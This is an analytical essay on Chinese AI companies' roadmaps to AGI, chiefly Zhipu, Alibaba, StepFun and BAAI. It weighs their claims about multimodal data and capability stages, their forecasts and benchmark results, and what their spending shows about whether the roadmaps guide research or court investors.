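StepFun's chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, made a similar point at the forum. He thought the choice between language and vision mattered less than how a model learns. Developers now train models largely to imitate static data that people have collected and cleaned. Language suits this method because it packs a lot of information into few symbols, while the useful information in images is sparse. Like Liang, he thought agents learn too little from feedback. He said an intern soon improves, whereas Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, hardly gets better with use.

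If Zhang is right, deploying today's models in the physical world would produce plenty of data, but the models would learn little from it. He still expects world models to be important, because they could help a system learn from fewer attempts.

### Why Zhipu started with code

Zhipu started with code because a computer can check it quickly and cheaply. If a program's tests take ten seconds, one computer can run them 8,640 times a day. An oven that takes three hours to bake a loaf can test a bread recipe only eight times a day, and somebody still has to taste each loaf. A developer can buy more ovens, but copying a program is almost free.

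In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Zhipu argues that long coding tasks teach a model skills that other work also requires: keeping track of a goal, using tools, dealing with errors and changing its approach. It says its results in cybersecurity confirm this. Its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software, and completed 130 tasks on a second test, ExploitGym.

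Those results are strong, but cybersecurity is similar to programming because the model still reads code and a computer can still check whether an attack works. Success in law or finance would be better evidence that the skills carry over, but Zhipu's pilots there had not yet brought in significant revenue. Handling dough is even less like programming, because debugging code doesn't teach a robot how hard to push.

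Still, Zhipu's software work is evidence that a model can outdo people in some respects without physical data. The oldest flaw that the company and its partners had found by the end of June had existed for more than 20 years without programmers noticing it.

Other Chinese developers also use vision mainly to support language. DeepSeek's OCR model turns long text into an image, which takes up fewer tokens than the words, and passes it to a language model. In July 2026, Tencent merged its language and multimodal departments under Yao Shunyu. TMTPOST interprets this as a move towards Liang's position, away from generating content and towards understanding context and acting on it. That seems a fair reading of Tencent's priorities, but a reorganisation isn't evidence of which data a model needs.

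### Zhipu's retreat from image and video research

In January 2026, Zhipu's Tang Jie called multimodal "sensory integration" a key priority for the year, in ChinaTalk's translation. He compared it to how people combine sight, sound and touch. Without it, he said, AI could not complete long tasks on phones and computers or enter the physical world. In May he promised that a natively multimodal model, built to handle several types of data together, would arrive within months.

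In September 2026, Zhipu said that its image and video research had done little to raise the upper limit of intelligence. Whether this is true depends on what "upper limit" means. The interim results had described it as what determines which tasks a model can handle. By that definition, sight must raise it, since a model that can't see a web page can't tell that a button is covering the text. The claim is more plausible if Zhipu meant reasoning, since learning to generate realistic images probably doesn't help a model trace a software fault through twenty steps.

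A month earlier, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3-Flash, trained on a "30T-scale" multimodal corpus, apparently meaning 30 trillion tokens. Zhipu's *Model Overview* lists images, videos and files among the model's inputs. The company also plans "unified native multimodal modelling" for its next base model. It wrote that how deeply a model can be trained depends partly on "how much of the world it has seen during pre-training", a view close to that of its opponents.

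Zhipu has most likely stopped expecting image and video research to make its models more intelligent, but still wants to train them on images and video. These positions are compatible, since a developer can teach a model to read a diagram without trying to build the best video generator.

Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price, but this does not show how much training on images helped. The company changed the architecture at the same time, and its results don't give the share of images or video in the corpus or include a comparison with a model trained on text alone.

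The model also doesn't show that Zhipu now thinks AGI needs physical data. The documentation's main example of vision is turning screenshots or screen recordings into working applications. Web pages are digital, so a computer can compare the model's copy with the original. This use of images extends Zhipu's bet on code by giving the model more digital work that a computer can check.

### Emu3 and world models

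The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, has gone furthest in treating all data alike. For its model Emu3, described in a *Nature* paper in February 2026, BAAI turned text, images and video into discrete symbols and trained one network to predict the next symbol, as a language model does. Many image generators instead use diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture is left.

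According to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Emu3 performed about as well as leading specialised models at understanding and generation. The researchers then added robot actions to the symbols and tested the model on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out several instructions in a row. Huang said it performed as well as models designed for robotics.

This is good evidence that one training method can cover very different data, but much weaker evidence that AGI needs that data. Testing the need would require removing the images and seeing whether the model became worse at reasoning or at learning the robot task. CALVIN is also a simulation, so the arm never dealt with anything the programmers had left out.

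Huang makes a stronger claim about Emu3.5, released in 2025. He said that with more parameters, data and computing power, the model began to understand and predict physical dynamics, including cause and effect. The useful test would be an unfamiliar case, because a model that has seen thousands of films of bread may correctly predict that a loaf will rise but fail to predict what happens if the baker forgets the salt.

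Huang doesn't think video will be enough either. A robot may be able to avoid a wall without being able to tell whether it is concrete, wood or glass, and he wants models to learn from scientific experiments and measurements of molecules as well. He thinks only language data has reached its limit. Zhipu agrees that publicly available data is nearly exhausted, but its solution is to have models generate more and check it. This can supply almost endless new programming problems, but somebody has to measure the strength of an untested kind of concrete.

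*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, sets out three criteria for judging a world model: how accurate its forecasts are, whether they are physically consistent and whether they help a system make decisions. A model can meet one criterion and fail another, so impressive video is poor evidence that a model can help with planning. For example, a world model might produce a beautiful and physically possible film of dough on a table but fail to predict that this particular dough will stick. A simple model that outputs only "too wet" or "about right" would be more useful to a robot deciding whether to add flour.

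Investors are funding world models without waiting for better evidence. The Information reported that FaceMind, a world-model start-up based in Shanghai and Hong Kong, had raised $20 million in seed money in 2026. A year earlier, the investors its founder approached had preferred apps for AI agents.

### Where text has been enough

AI's recent successes in mathematics are the best support for Zhipu's side. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, required no measurements of real fluids. But to predict whether a river will flood a village, an engineer needs measurements of the riverbed as well as the equations.

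All of this is consistent with Wu's claim, which is about work such as designing cars, not about mathematics or coding. But the proof is evidence against the view that a model needs a body, or at least a camera, before it can reason at a very high level.

Some digital successes also depend indirectly on physical data. Qwen3.8-Max shrank part of a chip design entirely in software, but engineers had built the design tools using measurements of real chips. Where a good simulator exists, a developer can turn a physical problem into something close to a coding problem. Physical data matters most where there is no such simulator, as with the long-term effects of a new drug.

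Zhipu's standard for AGI, original knowledge on a par with relativity, fits this pattern. General relativity explained a small discrepancy that astronomers had already measured in Mercury's orbit, and it became famous only after others photographed stars during the eclipse of 1919. Einstein did no experiments to arrive at the theory, which seems to favour text, and a model could have read the Mercury measurements as text. But somebody had to make those measurements first, and reasoning alone could not have produced the photographs.

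### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these results comes from an experiment that changed only the data. Such an experiment would train four models with the same architecture and total computing power on the same large body of text and code, and vary only the rest of their training.

| Model | The rest of its training |
|---|---|
| Reader | More text and code |
| Viewer | Images and video from the internet |
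| Passenger | Recordings of everything the Operator does and measures |
| Operator | Robots and laboratory instruments under its own control |

The Passenger and the Operator would receive the same sights and measurements, but only the Operator would choose the actions. Researchers would then test all four on mathematics, programming and law, and on physical tasks with materials none of them had encountered, such as a new kind of dough or glue.

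If Zhipu is right, the Reader should be at least as good as the others at mathematics, programming and law, and should need only a little practice with the glue. For Wu to be right, the models with physical data must clearly win on the physical tasks, but they could tie in mathematics. Zhao's claim that multimodal models are the next paradigm would need stronger evidence, such as a Viewer that also reasons better about law. Spiegel would expect the Operator to beat the Passenger, because he thinks acting matters more than watching.

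Zhang Xiangyu might expect little difference between the models at first. To test his view, the researchers would have to let the models keep learning on the job for a month and see whether any improved the way an intern does.

Measuring how much practice each type of data saves would also help. If the Reader needs 1,000 hours with a robot to match the Operator at handling dough, and the Viewer needs only 100, video has saved 900 hours of robot time. A developer could compare that saving with the cost of training on video. The result might well differ for dough and for drugs.

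Researchers could add a fifth model that gets physical data only at the end of training, as in Alibaba's roadmap. If that model did as well as the Operator, Zhipu would lose little by working on code first and buying robots later. If it did much worse, Zhipu might have to train a new base model from the beginning.

The full experiment would be expensive. Zhipu could run a cheaper version by training two small models with the architecture of GLM-5.3-Flash, one on the multimodal corpus and one on the same amount of text. It has already made a similar comparison for post-training, with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Small models might give misleading results, because some abilities appear only in large ones. The experiment would directly test Zhipu's September explanation, but not Wu's claim about cars.

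## Which stage has been reached, and how anyone could tell

Chinese developers disagree about where AI stands now as well as where it is going. In March 2026, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi said that AGI had arrived. Five months later, Zhipu placed itself partway through a series of stages, the last of which falls short of Zhipu's own definition of AGI.

| Date | Speaker | Where the speaker placed AI |
|---|---|---|
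| September 2024 | Jiang Daxin, StepFun | Breakthroughs in all three phases |
| December 2024 | Zhang Fan, Zhipu | Products at level three of five, projects aimed at level four |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Autonomous action, the second of three stages |
| November 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | The "very beginning" of the transition towards AGI |
| March 2026 | Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | AGI achieved |
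| April 2026 | Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | About 20% of the way to AGI |
| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Agents, with continual learning unsolved |
| August 2026 | Zhipu | Between Coding and Co-work |
| September 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | Far from recursive self-improvement |

Luo's two statements came about a month apart. In the later one, reported in The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*, she put progress towards AGI at about 20% and thought it could arrive within two years. *早报* (2026), from the Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿), carried the same forecast on 25 April. AI can't have regressed from AGI to 20% of the way there in a month, so she was probably using the term in two senses. In the later interview, she also said that research that used to take about 40 weeks now took her team of 100 three to four weeks with agents. If AI that speeds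 up research tenfold is only 20% of the way to AGI, her standard in April was very high.

Definitions also explain most of the spread between companies, which could agree on exactly what an agent can do and still place it at different stages. An agent might finish a day's programming, hand it to an engineer for review and forget her corrections by the next job. Luo might have called that agent AGI in March. Wu would put it in his second stage, and Liang would say it is missing the next step on his staircase. Zhipu would put it at level three on the 2024 list and at Co-work on the 2026 ladder.

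Some of the disagreement may be about facts, such as how far AI already improves itself. Li Xinma reports that people had "zero participation" in Qwen3.8-Max's month of training experiments, whereas Tang says people still set the goals and review the risky changes at Zhipu. Both accounts could be true, since they describe different systems. In that case, Alibaba would have reached part of its third stage while the industry is still in the second.

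### Forecasts with dates

Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reported that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, found superintelligence too vague a concept to pin to a timeline. A week earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that it could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang said that matching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects but probably still falling far short in many.

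The part about surpassing people was almost certain to be right, since AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players years before Zhang spoke. But if nobody in 2030 can name many kinds of mental work where AI is far behind, his forecast that it would fall short will have been too cautious.

Luo's forecast is more precise. She expected progress to reach 60 to 70% by the end of 2026. A rise from 20% to 65% in eight months is about 5.6 points a month, and at that rate AI would reach 100% in mid-2027, well within her two-year forecast. She may have meant two years as an outer limit or expected the last part to be slower. But she didn't say what the percentages measure, so nobody can tell at the end of 2026 whether AI has reached 65%. Tang's ten-year plan puts AGI in 2033, five years after Luo's latest date, although his version of AGI is more demanding.

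Zheng Bo, a technology vice-president in Alibaba's AI business group, made a narrower forecast. Beijing Business Today (北京商报, 2026), in *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款*, reported that he expects a single model that generates images, video and music, and also understands the world, within three years of September 2026. "Understands the world" is vague, but anyone can check the rest by asking one model for an image, a video and a piece of music. Such a model would largely complete the third step of StepFun's plan, unified understanding and generation, for which Jiang gave no date.

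The Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报, 2026) ran part of an interview with MiniMax's Yan Junjie under a heading that predicted disruptive development in 2027. The heading is of little use as a forecast because it gives a year but no specific event, and something disruptive happens in AI every year.

### Tests for Zhipu's thresholds

Zhipu's 2026 roadmap is the easiest of the roadmaps to test because the company has named the obstacle between each stage and the next. It has not set pass marks, and the measurements below are one way to supply them.

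| Rung to reach | What to measure | What would show a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Share of the model's programs that pass tests it has neither written nor seen | The share stays high on unfamiliar projects |
| Agent | Success on jobs that take a person 1, 4 and 16 hours, with something going wrong midway in half of them | Success falls only a little with length or after the fault |
| Co-work | Professionals' total hours with and without the model, and the errors left in the finished work | Fewer hours and no more errors |
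| Autonomous AI | Share of the work the model approves that experts later find to be wrong | The share is no higher than for work that professionals approve |

The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* notes that the industry is starting to judge models partly by their success rate on long tasks. That measure would work for the Agent stage. Co-work is harder to measure, because a professional's willingness to review the work can be misleading. A lawyer may save hours by skimming a contract that looks polished, and miss its mistakes. Researchers could hide an error in 20 of 100 contracts and count how many she finds. If she finds only eight, the model hasn't reached the Co-work stage, even if she is happy with it.

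A test for Autonomous AI should measure how much of the work a model releases is wrong, as well as how often the model judges its work correctly. Suppose a model completes 1,000 jobs and gets 900 right. If it approves everything, its judgement is correct 90% of the time, but it catches none of the bad jobs. If it instead catches 80 of the 100 bad jobs and wrongly rejects 45 good ones, it releases 855 good jobs and 20 bad ones, so about 2.3% of what customers receive is wrong (20 ÷ 875). That error rate might be acceptable for product descriptions, but it would be disastrous for a payment system.

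### "Fully traversed" and "co-work"

Zhipu's claim that it has "fully traversed" coding fits poorly with its own results. The claim covers the first half of 2026, before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. In the company's in-house coding evaluation, GLM-5.3 raised the completion rate by over 50% compared with GLM-5.2. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, GLM-5.2 must have completed fewer than two-thirds of the tasks (100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67), or fewer than half if Zhipu meant percentage points. Zhipu also said that the gains from this sort of training had not levelled off.

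The claim is reasonable if it means only that Zhipu's models have completed some coding jobs of every size, but it doesn't show that they do so reliably. Zhipu could settle the matter by publishing the completion rate for each task length from the same evaluation, alongside the improvement.

Zhipu was more careful about cybersecurity, saying that the field had entered the "validation phase" of Co-work, which means the company is still finding out whether its model has crossed the threshold. The model's main scores are mixed. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an outside result from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser. This is good evidence of the model's skill, because Epoch AI is an American research group with no obvious reason to favor Zhipu.

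But these results belong to the Agent stage. They show that a model can finish a hard chain of steps, while Co-work depends on what happens when a professional receives the work. Zhipu's public record of software flaws is closer to what is needed, because vendors and national databases confirm the entries. Zhipu itself acknowledges that its benchmark scores, by contrast, are self-reported. To show that it has reached Co-work, it would also have to publish how many reports turned out to be false and how long people spent checking them. If a team spends an hour on each of 100 reports and finds ten real flaws, the reports save time only if the team would have needed more than 100 hours to find those ten itself.

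Zhipu's best evidence for Co-work comes from software engineering. It described its inference agent, which halved the time needed to develop operators, as an internal validation of its co-work approach. Time saved on real work is the right thing to measure, but the figure comes from one team at the company that built the model and doesn't cover other professions, such as law.

### Results on paid work

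The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring Co-work across many occupations. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That result is more than a year old and predates GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show what AI agents can do now.

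At a 2.5% success rate, a client who checks every project saves time only if a review takes less than 2.5% of the time needed to do the job. If a later agent succeeded 40% of the time, a review could take up to 40% as long as the job. Judged only by time saved, that agent would have reached Co-work for many projects that are quick to check, even though it would still fail more often than it succeeded.

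Even a high score wouldn't show that models can do every job. A freelance client usually specifies a product, such as an animation or a floor plan, while a research group also expects its staff to notice what matters. According to KrASIA's *Xiaomi's Luo Fuli says Claude Fable 5 is an interim step* (2026), Luo made a similar distinction in June, saying that models can check that they carried out an experiment accurately but lag behind top researchers in knowing when to abandon an unproductive direction.

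The nearest comparison for Chinese models is on coding agents. She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Kimi model scored 55 on the broader Artificial Analysis index, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Opus 5.5 at 58.

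Neither score shows how often a client would accept Kimi K3.1 Pro's work, which is what Co-work requires.

### How far behind the leaders

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each open-weight model lagged behind the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any open-weight model, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

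A gap in points, by contrast, can change within weeks. She Zongming reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the distance between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. American companies then released new models, and within six weeks the gap was back to about where it started. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

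Other estimates for 2026 are mostly between two and four months:

- Luo said two to three months in April.
- Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.
- Shen (2026), in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, quoted an Alibaba Cloud manager who put China "100 days behind" in June.
- *How far behind is open-source AI?* put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months.

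The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even without meaning to, because its questions end up in their training data. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

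These figures suggest that an American laboratory will probably be the first to reach any stage based on general capability, with a Chinese one following within a year. They are much less useful for predicting when that will happen, because three months is tiny compared with the 15-year range that Tang gave for superintelligence. Moonshot, the Chinese company closest to the leaders, has published no levels of its own, but it could reach one of Zhipu's before Zhipu does.

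A short lag behind someone else's discovery doesn't show how quickly a company could make the discovery itself. According to ChinaTalk, Lin Junyang said in January, when he still led Alibaba's Qwen models, that American computing power might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. He thought much of the American computing power went into research on the next generation, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. A company can catch up on reasoning models once it has seen one work, but if the next stage depends on an untried idea, the company that has the computing power to run more failed experiments has the advantage.

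A Chinese company could still be first at something specific, as Zhipu's CyberGym score suggests. It could also be the first to announce that it has reached a stage, which any company can easily do while there are no agreed tests.

### Abilities that don't come in order

A ladder assumes that a system on one rung can do everything on the rungs below. Psychologists call a test with this property a Guttman scale. With one pass-or-fail test per rung, Zhipu's five rungs allow 32 combinations of results (2⁵), but only six fit a ladder: passing none, only the lowest, the lowest two and so on up to all five. Researchers could test 20 models and count how many fit. If most did, the ladder would describe something real about how AI develops. If many models passed a test but failed one on a lower rung, the ladder would mainly describe the order in which Zhipu hopes to sell its products.

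Current models give some reason for doubt. Luo says they can check whether they carried out an experiment accurately, which sounds like the ability Zhipu requires for its top stage. But they struggle to choose an experiment worth doing, and no stage of Zhipu's roadmap tests for that. A hospital that bought a model because of the stage it had reached might find that it does excellent analysis but chooses the wrong questions.

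Giving each field its own position helps, but any overall position depends on how a company combines them. Suppose a model is on the fourth rung in coding and security and the second in law and finance. Its overall position could be four if the company uses the best result, two if it uses the worst, or three if it uses the average, even though the model isn't on the third rung in any field. Zhipu's statement that its work lay between the second and fourth rungs is therefore more informative than a single number would have been.

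### From a roadmap to a forecast

To forecast when AI will reach a stage, a company needs a test that stays the same. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index show the problem with a changing test. Zhipu told shareholders that, as of 27 August 2026, its models had risen from 32 to 60 on the index in about 11 months. Four weeks later, Li Xinma wrote that Qwen3.8-Max led every Chinese model, including GLM-5.3, with a score of 45. The scores were lower almost certainly because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, not because GLM-5.3 had got worse. Raschka says the tests change between versions of the index, and used a separate index with a common scale for that reason.

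The company also needs a pass mark and results from several dates. Suppose it decided that AI would reach Co-work at 90% on the Remote Labor Index, and that the best score then rose from 2.5% to 40% in a year. A straight line through those two results reaches 90% after another 16 months, while an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, reaches it after about 10. With only two results, the company couldn't tell which forecast was right.

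A single model release can change the forecast more than the choice of curve does. Suppose the 40% came from one new model and the next best scored only 20%. Without the new model, a straight line would take another four years to reach 90%, over two and a half years longer than with it.

More results would narrow this range only if progress continues for the same reasons. A forecaster would have to identify the resources driving progress and estimate whether their supply will last. For Zhipu, that means estimating how many chip it can get and how many training environments it can build, since it has called building them the new bottleneck. For Alibaba's last stage, it would also mean estimating when carmakers and laboratories will hand over their data, which none of the benchmarks here measures.

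Zhipu is the best placed of the three to start. It already has a staged roadmap and an in-house evaluation, and it must report to shareholders every six months. It could fix a set of tasks for each stage, have an outside group run them before each report, and publish the scores beside its previous forecast. After two or three years, investors would know how reliable its forecast dates are.

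## Whether the roadmaps guide research or address investors

A company can use a roadmap to AGI to direct its research, but also to persuade people to buy its shares or rent its computing power. Alibaba sells cloud services, Zhipu announced a sale of new shares two days before Tang Jie sent staff his research plan, and StepFun is preparing to list its shares. Observers therefore disagree about whether these roadmaps show a real commitment to AGI or are mainly advertising.

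### The case for each reading

The best evidence that the companies are committed to their goals is that the goals predate the sales pitches. Fortune (2025) reported that Eddie Wu named AGI as Alibaba's "primary objective" in February 2025, seven months before he presented his three stages. Tang's ten-year plan dates from 2023, more than two years before Zhipu had public shareholders.

If the commitment is real, it undermines the common view that Chinese companies focus mainly on applications and leave frontier research to Americans. NBC News challenged that view in an October 2025 article on Alibaba's public embrace of AGI and superintelligence, according to *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's Helen Toner commented for the article. In ChinaTalk, the writer Afra Wang argued that Wu is a believer. He rarely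 speaks in public, and Chinese technology executives usually use phrases such as "empowering thousands of industries" rather than talk of surpassing people.

In his introduction to Wang's essay, ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider agreed that Wu seemed sincere, but thought the jump in Alibaba's shares probably explained the new tone better than anything else. The shares had jumped on the growth of Alibaba's cloud business and its renewed promise to spend on AI. Investors had already shown, with companies such as Nvidia and Oracle, that they would pay for a stake in AI's success.

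Wu's stages suit a company that sells computing power. An agent that works all night uses more of it than a chatbot answering a question, and a model that runs its own training experiments uses more still. The investment research firm Morningstar took Wu's forecast for data-centre energy use as a good sign for cloud revenue. Even Alibaba's free models can help sales. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a Chinese strategy of giving models away to encourage adoption, then charging for integration and support.

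Wu's sincerity can't settle the question, because he could believe in superintelligence and also want to sell the computers it runs on. The companies' spending and cuts are better evidence.

### What Alibaba has paid for

Alibaba has kept its promise to spend. In February 2025 it announced RMB 380 billion of spending over three years. It had spent over RMB 244 billion after six quarters, or about 64% in half the time, according to iFeng. TechNode's *Alibaba CEO says AI bubble unlikely in next three years* (2025) reports that the company had already suggested the original sum might be too small.

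Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% in the June quarter of 2026 while its profit fell 76%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). iFeng reported that Alibaba's free cash flow was negative RMB 34.5 billion in the September quarter, and that Wu doesn't expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

But most of this money buys data centres, which can be profitable without superintelligence. Rao Fuying reports that Wu expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years (饶 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). If he is right, the spending makes sense even if AI never gets past his second stage. Tencent, which has published no stages, spent RMB 65.1 billion in the September quarter, more than Alibaba's RMB 50.5 billion.

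The forecast that data centres will use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it implies growth of about 26% a year (10^(1/10) ≈ 1.26). Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew by 53% in the year to the September quarter of 2026. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since chips tend to do more work per unit of energy over time, but ordinary demand for cloud services could account for the whole increase.

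Alibaba's other spending is better evidence of its priorities. In the quarter when Wu presented the roadmap, the company spent at least as much on a price war in food delivery as on infrastructure. iFeng estimates that the price war cost Alibaba about RMB 35 billion. Capital expenditure was about RMB 31.5 billion, calculated from the RMB 50.5 billion Alibaba spent in the same quarter a year later, after 60% growth.

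A year later, the company had cut the food-delivery spending to roughly RMB 10 billion a quarter and agreed to sell its games business, reportedly for more than US$1.5 billion. These moves are better evidence of commitment than the speech, but a company with no interest in superintelligence might have made them too, because the price war had become expensive and the cloud business was growing quickly.

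The closest thing to a research budget in Alibaba's accounts is the results of the division that combines its model laboratory with the Qwen apps. In the September quarter, the division had revenue of RMB 4.4 billion and an adjusted loss of RMB 10.5 billion, three times the loss a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app. The accounts don't separate the two, and only the investment in AI capabilities is likely to bring self-iteration closer. The accounts also show no budget for collecting the raw physical data that Wu's last stage requires.

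If Wu meant the roadmap to raise the share price, the effect didn't last. Alibaba's shares fell about 43% between the start of 2026 and its November results. In August it still sold HK$80 billion of new shares and said it would put all the proceeds into AI. The sale diluted existing shareholders, which is some evidence that Alibaba wanted computing power for its own sake, or at least for the cloud revenue.

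### Zhipu's formula

Zhipu makes the connection between AGI and money explicit with a formula:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

The upper limit of a model's intelligence determines which tasks it can handle, and therefore how much each token can be worth. Token consumption measures how much customers use the model. In Zhipu's example, a model can produce several orders of magnitude more value by repairing a flaw in working software than by chatting, with the same number of tokens.

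In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Zhipu compared the rungs of its ladder with existing markets.

| Rung | Comparable spending | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Internet search | US$100 billion |
| Coding | Software research and development | US$500 billion |
| Agent | None given | None given |
| Co-work | Knowledge work | US$5 trillion |
| Longer term, with no rung named | New operating systems, new ways of using computers and upgrades across industry | US$30 trillion |

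Zhipu warned that these were rough estimates from public industry data, that nobody had independently verified them, and that investors should not rely on them unduly. The warning is justified because the US$5 trillion is spending on knowledge work, and most of that money would never reach an AI company. If models did all that work for a tenth of the price, their developers would together collect US$500 billion and customers would keep the rest. Zhipu's revenue was about US$142 million in the first half of 2026. Twice that amount, to cover a full year, is less than 0.06% of its estimate for coding alone.

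Nobody can calculate the formula, because the upper bound of intelligence has no unit. Zhipu, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology, said in its annual results that this upper bound determines pricing power. If it stands for the price of a token, the formula reduces to revenue equals price times quantity.

Intelligence and price can also move in opposite directions. If a customer switches from GLM-5.2 to the better and far cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash and uses the same number of tokens, the customer gets more commercial value by the formula, but Zhipu's revenue from that customer falls by 90%. The formula therefore describes what customers gain better than what Zhipu earns. In the glossary of its interim results, Zhipu replaced the upper bound with "task value density", the economic output per token, which is closer to what Zhipu seems to mean.

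Still, the formula gives Zhipu a reason to do research. Its first term implies that better models open up more valuable work, and Zhipu says each sharp rise in its revenue came after an improvement in its models. A company that believed only in the second term would try to sell as many cheap tokens as possible.

### What Zhipu has paid for

Zhipu's accounts for the first half of 2026 support the view that it puts research first.

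| Item | First half of 2025, RMB million | First half of 2026, RMB million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 | +400% |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 | +34% |
| Selling and marketing | 209 | 178 | −15% |
| Loss | 2,358 | 2,072 | −12% |

Zhipu spent 2.23 yuan on research and development for every yuan of revenue, and it cut marketing while research grew. It also deliberately reduced the licensing of models that customers run on their own computers. This on-premise business had a gross margin of 38%, compared with 25% for the cloud services that replaced it as the main source of revenue. Giving up the higher margin suggests that Zhipu wasn't trying to maximise immediate profit. However, cloud revenue grew more than 28-fold, and investors may value such growth more than a high margin.

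Shareholders' money seems to have made a large difference to Zhipu's research spending, which was flat through 2025, at about RMB 1.59 billion in each half, and rose only after the company listed in January 2026. By the end of June, Zhipu had spent all of the HK$3.4 billion from the listing that it had set aside for research, but only 37% of the money set aside for business partners and strategic investments.

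In July 2026 Zhipu sold 19.78 million new shares for HK$31.4 billion. It divided the net proceeds as follows, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026):

- 55% for research and development, including staff and computing power;
- 15% for business expansion, investments and acquisitions;
- 30% for working capital and general corporate purposes.

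The research share is about RMB 15 billion, seven times what Zhipu spent on research in the first half of the year. But that share is smaller than the 70% Zhipu allotted to research when it listed, while the share for working capital has risen from 10% to 30%.

The four research areas in this notice are the priorities of Tang's Touch High Plan. Both documents also describe the same society of agents, so investors and researchers received much the same plan within days of each other. Zhipu didn't say how much money each area would get, so shareholders can't tell whether interpretability, for example, will receive substantial or only token funding.

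How much research Zhipu can afford also depends on investors' enthusiasm. It raised the HK$31.4 billion by issuing shares equal to 4.25% of the enlarged company, at HK$1,588 each. To raise the same amount at the January listing price of HK$116.20, it would have needed to issue about 270 million shares, or 61% as many as already existed. Zhipu therefore funds its pursuit of AGI partly by convincing investors that AGI is worth pursuing. Demand for the July shares exceeded supply, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise $68 billion*, though Zhipu had offered them at a 13% discount.

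Talk of AGI doesn't guarantee a high share price. Tang wrote in his July letter that Zhipu "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications" (Jiang, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). On the next trading day, Zhipu's shares were almost flat while MiniMax's fell 17%, days after Yan Junjie's salary pledge. By the end of August, Zhipu had lost nearly half its peak June value, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

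Zhipu's choice of research is harder to interpret because the company concentrates on coding, which is both the second stage of its roadmap and its largest source of revenue. Its retreat from image and video research is also ambiguous, since the reason could be that such work does little for AGI or that it does little for sales of coding tools. Research that would have no customers for several years would be a clearer sign of commitment to the roadmap.

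StepFun's actions fit its roadmap less well, since its latest releases are a phone and a coding model. But it is looking for robotics specialists, a small sign that the longer plan still matters.

### Running models and training them

All of these plans depend on chips that Chinese companies can't freely buy. Zhipu runs its models for customers on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which it calls a primary resource for inference, but it doesn't say the same about training. It told shareholders that it relies on other companies for computing power, and it plans to use part of the July money to buy and lease more.

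Inference is easier than training to move to new chips because separate groups of chips can handle separate requests, and if one group fails, the system can send its requests elsewhere. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the rest. Zhipu found the limited memory and bandwidth of Chinese chips difficult to work with even for inference. It can use these chips to sell services based on its current models, but it may have to wait for better chips to train a larger base model.

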